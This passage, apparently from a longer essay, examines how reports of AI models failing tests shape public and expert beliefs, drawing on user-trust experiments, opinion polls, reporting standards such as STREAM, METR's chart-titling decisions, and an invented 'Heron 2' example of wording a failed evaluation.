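In the same paper, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether projection affects people's willingness to use a real product, the chatbot Dewey on the website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a prewritten answer that people have checked. When it picks the wrong one, the user gets good advice on a different question.

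For example, parents asked Dewey which car seat to buy. One wrong answer explained where in the car to install the seat, and another discussed brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake. The researchers selected five such pairs of real conversations, in which parents had rated the two answers equally useless but judged one misunderstanding much more likely to come from a reasonable person.

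In one experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each saw three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Half saw useless answers that were more understandable mistakes, and half saw stranger ones. Confidence in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more among those who saw the stranger mistakes, and trust fell 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot link was chosen by 39% of those who had seen the stranger mistakes and 49% of the others.

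The two groups saw different mistakes but judged the same chatbot, Dewey, so the difference in their confidence cannot reflect a difference in its quality. The effect on later use is less certain. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of one group (about six people) and 3.3% of the other (about 15) asked Dewey a question.

### An experiment with a diagram tool

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same pattern in what people would pay for an AI tool, but did not. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a tool that draws diagrams from written descriptions. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

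The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth.

People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. All of these bids are cautious, since someone who cares only about expected winnings and thinks the tool will succeed 90% of the time should bid 45 cents. But participants now had to write the descriptions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool.

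Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.161). The table compares this experiment with the two that found an effect.

| | School mathematics | Parenting chatbot | Diagram tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 809 online recruits | 905 current or expecting parents | 577 US adults |
| What each person saw | One success or failure | Three useful answers, two useless ones | Ten attempts with one, three or five errors |
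| What the researchers varied | How hard the problem was for people | How understandable the mistakes were | Number of errors and complexity of the diagrams |
| Outcome | Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | Confidence, trust and choice of link | Bid to use the tool |
| Result | Larger fall after easy failures | Larger fall after stranger mistakes | No significant effect of complexity |

The diagram experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the mathematics experiment, so it doesn't show that people don't mind when AI fails easy tasks. Anthis and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of about five cents in bids for a 50-cent reward. If easy failures lowered expectations by 5 percentage points more than hard ones, as in the mathematics experiment, bids would differ by only about 2.5 cents. The confidence interval includes that value, running from roughly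 one cent in the opposite direction to four cents in the expected one.

Two of its other results are consistent with the mathematics experiment. In a questionnaire, participants expected AI to be significantly less useful after easy errors than after hard ones. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. But this subgroup effect comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test.

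The design may also have weakened any effect. Participants saw ten results and then a summary of the error rate, which left them less to infer from any one mistake. The diagrams had only three to seven boxes, so the easy and hard diagrams probably differed less than the easy and hard mathematics problems did.

Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people care more about whether they can predict a tool's failures than about whether the failures look human. People rely on a calculator, for example, because they know what it can do, even though it is nothing like a person. In the experiment, the errors followed an obvious pattern whether they fell on the easy or the hard diagrams. The researchers propose testing this explanation by making the pattern harder to spot.

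### From one question to another

A model's failure on one subject can also affect what people expect of it on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize from one answer. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard tests, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

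For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore looked for pairs where people did, and trained a small language model to predict when this would happen. It predicted a 46% chance that a person would change an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. These simulated figures show how often people would change their estimates, but not by how much.

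Some of the predictions are consistent with people judging a model as they would judge a person. If a model answers a basic question about color correctly, people are unlikely to change what they expect of it on a difficult chemistry question. If it gets the color question wrong, they are more likely to expect less of it in chemistry.

People seldom generalize between unrelated subjects, so someone who hears that a model failed a river-crossing puzzle may still trust it to translate a letter. The headline "AI cannot reason" might reduce trust more, because people think many tasks require reasoning. Vafa and colleagues did not test headlines, so this is only a guess.

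They also found that after seeing GPT-4 answer one question correctly, people were too sure that it would answer others correctly. Of eight models, GPT-4 best matched the expectations of users willing to rely on a model when they thought it more likely right than wrong. It scored worst for users who would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure, although the gap was small (0.379 against 0.392 for the best model).

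### Seeing a mistake and reading about one

In these experiments, people judged an AI system whose answers they had seen. News readers usually see only a description of the failure and have to decide whether it also applies to newer versions, other companies' models or a different set-up. None of the experiments tested that decision. They also did not vary the qualifiers in a report, for example by telling some participants that a failed test was two years old or that the model had only one attempt, though experiments on caveats in science news have varied similar wording.

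The participants also differ from the readers who matter most for policy. Researchers recruited most of them online and paid them no more than a few dollars, while a minister may have advisers, more time and stronger reasons to get the answer right. But experts can get it wrong too, because they also have to guess how results on one task carry over to another. Before Active Site's laboratory trial, the forecasters, who included biosecurity experts and virologists, greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI.

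Researchers also measured how those forecasters responded to a real negative finding, which is rarely done with experts. After learning the results, fewer than half of those who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak. But they received the results directly, so their answers don't show how they would have responded to a shortened newspaper account.

If human projection carries over to news stories, failures on simple tasks should lower readers' expectations most. People also like to share such failures. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* collected questions on which a wrong answer would look absurd. A reader who mostly sees failures of this kind could underestimate AI on harder work, even if every story is accurate.

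### What the public thinks AI can do

The polls described here sampled the general public or, in one case, working people, so they do not show what journalists or officials believe. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,122 US adult citizens "How capable do you think AI is now" at ten tasks "compared to people who do these things professionally", and also asked about its abilities a decade from now. The table combines "much" and "somewhat" better into one figure, and does the same for worse. The margin of error is 3.9 points.

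| Task | Better than professionals now | About equal now | Worse now | Not sure | Better in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% | 57% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% | 44% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% | 34% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% | 32% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% | 23% |
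| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% | 16% |

People's opinions of AI's abilities vary by task. Nearly four times as many people thought AI was better than professionals at translation as thought it was better at therapy.

It is hard to say which answers were right, because the question did not specify a model, a user or a task. "Creating software" could mean writing a short program or maintaining a large one. Research is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists at troubleshooting questions, but answering them is only a small part of a virologist's job.

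In the same poll's ten-year predictions, 27% expected AI to be worse than professional scientists in 2035. Nine months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 80 years. Mathematics is only one part of science, but the low expectations already look wrong there.

The wording of a poll can be out of date. On November 21, 2026, YouGov asked in *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* whether AI "will be able to" solve problems that the best human mathematicians cannot. OpenAI's model had done so six months earlier. A respondent who did not know this could infer from the question that AI had not yet solved any such problem.

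In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This suggests they had underestimated it, although some may have been thinking of how quickly AI products spread rather than what models can do.

People may know more about their own work than about research or medicine. Verasight's *Many Americans in the labor force say AI could do some of their work* (2025) reports a summer 2025 survey of 971 Americans who were working or looking for work. Respondents said how much of what they did in their job "can be done with AI", regardless of how much AI they already used. Half answered "not much" or "none", 37% said "some", and 13% said "most" or "all".

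Survey answers don't measure what AI can do, even when they come from people who use it. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. A worker who has never tried a good tool could instead underestimate AI. In YouGov's survey, about half of respondents used AI tools less than once a month or never, so they had little experience to help them check what they read.

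More people have that experience now, but it may not have taught them much. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of 5,154 US adults surveyed in July 2026 had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Participants also judged whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. Their average score was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

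People who used AI every day averaged 49% on the test, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. The announcement does not list the test's statements, so they may have covered how AI works more than what it can do. If daily users know as little about what AI can do as about how it works, using a chatbot will not be enough to correct a false impression from the news.

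## Ways of reporting a negative finding, and whether they work

Readers can only take a finding's conditions into account if they know about them, so researchers, evaluators and standards bodies have proposed several ways to keep qualifiers with the finding. Most are untested, and the best experiments on careful wording come from health news.

### Bowman's rule

Bowman proposed that anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone set up the test to trick that model or a similar one. The proposal is based on the Bender Rule, that NLP researchers should name the language they study.

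The rule works well for the 2017 reading test whose results later papers cited as a fact about current systems. A writer who followed it would have to say something like "ReasoNet, a 2017 model that newer ones clearly outperform, did badly on passages that researchers had altered to fool such models". Few readers would take that as a description of 2020 systems.

The rule would have helped less with Apple's puzzles. The models were among the best of early 2025, and nobody had designed the puzzles to trick them. A report could follow all three parts and still leave out the token limit, the lack of tools for running code and the puzzles that had no solution. The second part also goes out of date, because "close to the best available" means little without a date.

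Bowman deliberately limited the rule to failures because researchers tend to repeat successes, but not failures, with each new generation of models. This reasoning is sound for standard benchmarks but weaker for single demonstrations, such as GPT-4's exchange with the TaskRabbit worker, which people retold for years without mentioning its conditions.

Bowman also wanted software that makes it easy to run an old analysis on a new model, and leaderboards that do this automatically. A reader would then get a current result instead of an old one with a warning.

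### Dates and directions

Becker and colleagues put "Early-2025 AI" in the title of their paper on experienced programmers, and Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in theirs on laboratory beginners. A title appears in search results and reference lists, so even someone who cites the paper without reading it passes on the date. The date roughly indicates which models the researchers used, which is especially useful when publication is slow. Hong and colleagues' paper came out in February 2026, but readers can see from its title that the models were from the previous summer.

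News reports may leave out the date in a paper's title. Reuters, Ars Technica and The Register all omitted it from their headlines about the programmers. The omission did little harm in July 2025, when the models were still fairly new, but it did more when people repeated the finding a year later. Even readers who see the date can't tell from it whether a newer model would do better, though it gives them a reason to check.

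Writers can also keep readers from mistaking the direction of an effect by stating it in words. Becker and colleagues usually left out the plus or minus sign and wrote "speedup" or "slowdown", though they admitted this was slightly imprecise because those words describe rates. METR's follow-up kept both the word and the sign, which made it easy for an academic review to count the 18% gain as a loss. "Tasks took 18% less time" would have been harder to misread.

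### How METR titled its chart

In August 2025, METR explained how it had chosen the title of the main chart from its trial of programmers. It expected people to share the chart widely and many of them to look at nothing else. It first considered reusing the paper's title, but that title gives only the topic, and METR thought viewers would draw their own conclusions while knowing less about the study than METR did.

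Another possible title was "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The evidence for an overestimate was stronger than the evidence for a slowdown, because the confidence interval came close to zero but stayed far from the speedup the programmers believed they had gotten. METR also expected the overestimate to hold in more settings than the 19% slowdown. And this title would have avoided the misreading METR feared most, that AI tools are useless.

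METR rejected a title about overestimation because it would have played down the slowdown, which was a real, measured effect. The slowdown also seemed to conflict with METR's earlier finding that AI agents could do longer and longer tasks. If METR had played down the slowdown, readers would have had good reason to trust its other results less.

METR started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added context. The final title included "Early-2025 AI Slows Down Experienced Open-Source Developers", and the subtitle gave the number of programmers and tasks and described the projects as large and complex. The present tense was a mistake, since "slows down" sounds like a general truth and "slowed down" would have been just as short.

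METR had learned from how people read that earlier research. It had measured a trend on software tasks that a program can score, but many people thought the trend applied to all tasks, which made AI look more capable than the evidence showed. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR later wished it had been clearer in the blog post. This suggests that a qualifier has to appear in the version people read.

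METR also writes its own summaries at every length from one sentence to the full report. It accepts that short summaries are always inaccurate to some degree, but if it wrote none, other people would write them with less information and perhaps less care. The policy works only if readers can understand each summary correctly on its own, and the unqualified wording in the trial's abstract did not allow that.

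### Listing the wrong conclusions

Becker and colleagues also list conclusions that their trial does not support. The table shortens them and gives the qualifier that each one preserves.

| Unsupported conclusion | Why the trial does not support it | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not speed up most programmers | The participants and projects were not typical of software work | Participants and task |
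| AI does not speed up people in other fields | The trial covered only software development | Task |
| Future models will not speed up these programmers | AI is improving quickly | Model version and date |
| Nobody could get a speedup from the same models on this work | Better prompts, scaffolds or further training might help | Elicitation effort |

Such a list is more useful than a general warning to be careful, because a reporter can compare a draft headline with it. For example, "AI coding tools make developers slower" is close to the first row. But a list helps only people who see it, and researchers can include only the mistakes they foresee. This list doesn't cover the mistake of reporting a 19% increase in time as a 19% drop in productivity.

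### Saying in advance what a pass and a fail would mean

When the AI Security Institute released RepliBench, it explained what failing the component tasks would suggest about replication and what passing them would not prove. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) made such statements part of a reporting standard, a checklist of 28 criteria for the documents in which AI companies report chemical and biological tests of a new model.

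Under one of these criteria, a company has to state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To get full credit, it also has to say which scores would count and whether it decided this before running the test.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical multiple-choice test about solving laboratory problems, on which novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, since a model could do well on the test without being much help in a laboratory.

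Bayes' rule shows why a report should include how hard a test was. Suppose a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it. A model with the ability fails an easy test 2% of the time and a hard test 60% of the time. A model without it fails the easy test 70% of the time and the hard test 99% of the time. Failing the easy test therefore lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 3%, while failing the hard test lowers it only to about 38%.

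| Test | Chance that the model is capable after a fail | Chance that the model is capable after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3% | 77% |
| Hard | 38% | 98% |

A model that fails an easy test almost certainly lacks the ability, but one that fails a hard test may well have it. Reporting only that "the model failed" doesn't distinguish these results. Deciding beforehand what a score will mean also stops evaluators from treating a low score as decisive but calling the test unreliable if the score is high.

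### Standards that require disclosure

McCaslin and colleagues write that a report "must include a list of the elicitation methods used in each evaluation", covering the prompts, tools, scaffold and way of sampling answers. Full credit requires more detail, including the limits on time or tokens. The company must also identify the version of the model it tested. If it tested only an earlier version than the one it released, full credit requires an estimate of how much the two differ in ability. In its 2023 account of GPT-4 and autonomous replication, OpenAI acknowledged such a difference but did not estimate its size.

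Reports should also cover safeguards. STREAM requires companies to state which safeguards were on and, if refusals affected the result, by how much. A model can score lower with its safeguards off, however. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that did worse on two chemical and biological tests without its safeguards, perhaps because the training that removed refusals had also damaged its abilities. It is therefore safer to test both versions than to assume that one of them shows the model's full ability.

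Companies should also report results under different conditions, or state that they did not test any. In an invented example from the standard, a model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% when larger limits and the best of five answers are added to that scaffold. Readers who see all three figures will not mistake the first for an upper bound.

All of this has to be in the model report itself. A company gets no credit for a human comparison score that appears only in the original paper about the test. This rule addresses the loss of qualifiers, since readers cannot be expected to look up a second document.

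STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could get full marks for perfectly describing a bad test. The first version also focuses on benchmarks and does not fully cover uplift trials. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three company reports, all published before STREAM, so the comparison can serve as a baseline but cannot show whether the standard improves reporting.

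Governments have begun to publish guidance too. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators on automated tests. It states, "Evaluators should report reasoning effort settings alongside results". Gringras and Salahshoor's audit shows the need for this, since most papers did not even mention whether a model's reasoning mode was on.

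The network also tells evaluators to record every change to prompts and settings, with the reason and effect. They should read the transcripts of failed runs, because a model may have misunderstood the instructions or made a formatting error. They should also compare their scores with those that the developer or others have published and investigate large differences. This comparison could reveal a poor scaffold before anyone reports a failure.

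The guidance also aims to prevent inflated scores. Evaluators who keep adjusting a prompt until a model does well on certain questions may end up with a prompt that works only on those questions. The network therefore recommends using one set of questions for adjustments and a separate set for the final result. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators who follow it still have to decide how to word a failure.

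According to the network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to have "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". External validity means that a result also holds outside the test. These requirements apply to the evidence, so a company could meet them and still publish a misleading one-line summary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on benchmarks in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and mainly for technical staff. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalize a result beyond what the benchmark was designed to measure. This advice therefore applies to reports of failure as well as success. NIST's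 *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a separate draft about uplift trials until February 22, 2027.

### Guidance for journalists

Reporting standards do not bind journalists, who have their own guidance. In 2012 the Science Media Centre, a UK organization that helps reporters cover science, published ten guidelines for science and health stories. These include giving the size and nature of a study, mentioning its main limitations if there is space, and avoiding misleading headlines. A reporter who followed them would give the number of participants in an uplift trial. But the guidelines predate modern language models, so the reporter could still leave out the model version and the elicitation effort.

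Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist, *Eighteen Pitfalls to Beware of in AI Journalism* (2022), mainly concerns hype, such as repeating a company's claims uncritically or comparing AI with people unfairly. It would help an editor more with a headline like "AI beats doctors" than with one like "AI cannot reason". Many of the same questions apply to both, including what the test measured and whether the comparison was fair. A reporter covering a failure also needs to ask which model the researchers tested and when, what they did to get its best performance, and whether a newer model is available.

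### Whether careful wording reaches readers

The best evidence that wording matters comes from a randomized trial of press releases. For *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues worked with nine press offices at journals, universities and funding bodies, and randomly assigned 312 health press releases to four groups. For one group, they proposed headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "is linked to" instead of "causes" for a correlation. For another, they proposed an explicit caveat about cause and effect. The third group got both proposals and the fourth got neither.

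The press offices did not always use the proposed wording, and some releases in the other groups were already carefully worded. The researchers therefore analyzed the 2,257 resulting news stories both by the group each press release had been assigned to and by the wording it actually contained. The first figure in each cell is for careful wording and the second is for the comparison.

| Outcome | By assignment | By actual wording |
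|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claim in the news matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| News story included the caveat | 15% / 10% | 20% / 0% |
| Release with a careful headline and claim got news coverage | 55% / 55% | 58% / 60% |
| Release with a caveat got news coverage | 53% / 56% | 66% / 52% |

The comparison by assignment is experimental, and it showed small effects on news content. Only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. The comparison by actual wording showed much larger differences, but it is observational. Press officers who choose careful wording may also handle the kinds of studies that journalists report carefully.

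The row about caveats is the most useful for people reporting AI tests. Journalists almost never added the caveat themselves, and even when the press release contained it, four out of five stories left it out. A separate caveat is evidently easy to cut, so it is probably safer to build the most important qualifier into the main claim, as in "failed in 40 attempts".

Readers can also take caveats into account. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019), Bott, Bratton and colleagues had participants read news stories with and without caveats. The caveats made readers more cautious about the findings but no less interested in the stories.

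These results apply only partly to AI. The trial concerned the difference between correlation and cause, not the age of a model or how much effort testers put into it. A warning that a correlation may not be causal gives readers a reason to doubt the claim, but the phrase "early-2025 AI" does so only if they know how quickly models change. The trial also depended on press offices, and many AI findings reach the public without them.

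An experiment on AI news could fill this gap. Researchers could show people different versions of a story about a model's past failure on a test, ask how likely a current model is to pass it, and then test that model. This would show whether a qualifier made readers' estimates more accurate, which a rating of caution does not.

### Caveats that bury the finding

Some people object that caveats can hide a real result. If METR had attached enough warnings to the slowdown it measured, readers might have concluded that the trial showed nothing, when it had shown that the programmers were wrong about their own speed. Companies could also use caveats to explain away an unwelcome result.

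The health studies found no sign that careful wording reduces a story's coverage or its readers' interest, which answers part of this objection. But the caveats in those studies were short, and the studies do not show the effect of including ten. A better safeguard is to keep only the qualifiers that would change what a reader concludes. For example, a short summary of METR's study needs to include the fact that participants knew their projects well, because AI may help more with unfamiliar code, but it matters less that most of them used Cursor.

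Vague caveats do the most to obscure a finding. "More research is needed" is true of almost every study, and readers can't tell from it which way the result might be wrong. "The model was still improving when it ran out of tokens" is also short, but readers can learn from it that the model's true ability may be higher than measured.

Meeting reporting criteria need not add much length. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. A report should also state plainly what a failure establishes. Active Site's trial, for example, refuted the forecasts of how many beginners would succeed.

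### Who chooses the takeaway

A harder objection is that whoever decides which conclusion and qualifiers to put first may choose the ones that suit their own views. Many of METR's researchers think AI is advancing quickly and worry that people are unprepared, so a title that played down the slowdown would have suited them. METR pointed out that if it overestimates AI, such a title would have led readers to do the same.

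METR could instead have published the data without any conclusion. It thought this would reduce the influence of its own views, but that readers would have more work to do and those in a hurry would make predictable mistakes. Publishing only the data is not neutral either, since researchers still choose what to measure and which comparison to show first.

Researchers can limit their own influence and still draw a conclusion. They can report the measured effect before interpreting it, as METR did, or commit to an interpretation before seeing the result. STREAM requires companies to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and to describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

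Another check is to imagine the opposite result. If METR had found that AI cut the time tasks took by 19%, it should have given the same details about the 16 programmers and their large, familiar projects. Researchers who qualify only their reports of failure will make AI look more capable than it is, even if every sentence they write is true. Bowman's rule therefore works best alongside an equally strict rule for reporting successes.

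### One result at three lengths

Suppose researchers tested an invented model, Heron 2, in October 2026. It had to take over a simulated hospital network and failed in all 40 attempts, each limited to 5 million tokens. In 28 attempts the model got stuck at the same step, and in the other 12 it was still making progress when it reached the limit. Its safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network.

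A poor headline would be:

> AI can't hack hospitals, study finds

A better one would be:

> AI model failed to take over simulated hospital network in October test

The poor headline generalizes from one model to all AI and from a simulation to real hospitals. It also uses "can't", which implies an upper limit on ability, instead of "failed", which describes what happened. The better headline is too short to include the token limit, but it doesn't contradict the longer versions.

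In a single sentence, the same mistake might look like this:

> Researchers have shown that today's AI models are not capable of attacking a hospital's computer network.

A better sentence would be:

> In October 2026, Heron 2 failed all 40 attempts to take over a simulated hospital network, but in 12 of them it was still making progress when it reached the limit of 5 million tokens.

The second sentence gives the model's name, the date and the number of attempts. If there is room for only one more condition, the token limit is the best choice, because readers can then see that a larger budget might have changed the result.

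A paragraph has room for the opposite mistake, too many vague caveats:

Heron 2 did not complete the task. The test may not reflect real conditions, and other models or methods might produce different results.

This is a better version:

> Heron 2 failed all 40 attempts to take over a simulated hospital network in October 2026. This is consistent with a success rate of up to about 7% in this set-up. The researchers used one scaffold and a limit of 5 million tokens per attempt. They switched off the model's safeguards, and nobody defended the network. The model got stuck at the same step in 28 attempts but was still making progress in the other 12 when it reached the token limit, so it might have succeeded with a higher limit. The researchers did not test other models, or whether Heron 2 could help a skilled attacker.

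Every statement in the poor paragraph is true, but most would fit any test of any model, and the result comes third. The better paragraph begins with the result, then gives conditions that each help the reader judge how far it applies. For example, the safeguards were switched off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the failures, and there were no defenders, so a real network might be harder to attack.

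The 7% comes from the same calculation as in the earlier example of 30 failed attempts (0.928^40 is about 5%). It is worth including because readers can easily take "0 out of 40" to mean "never".
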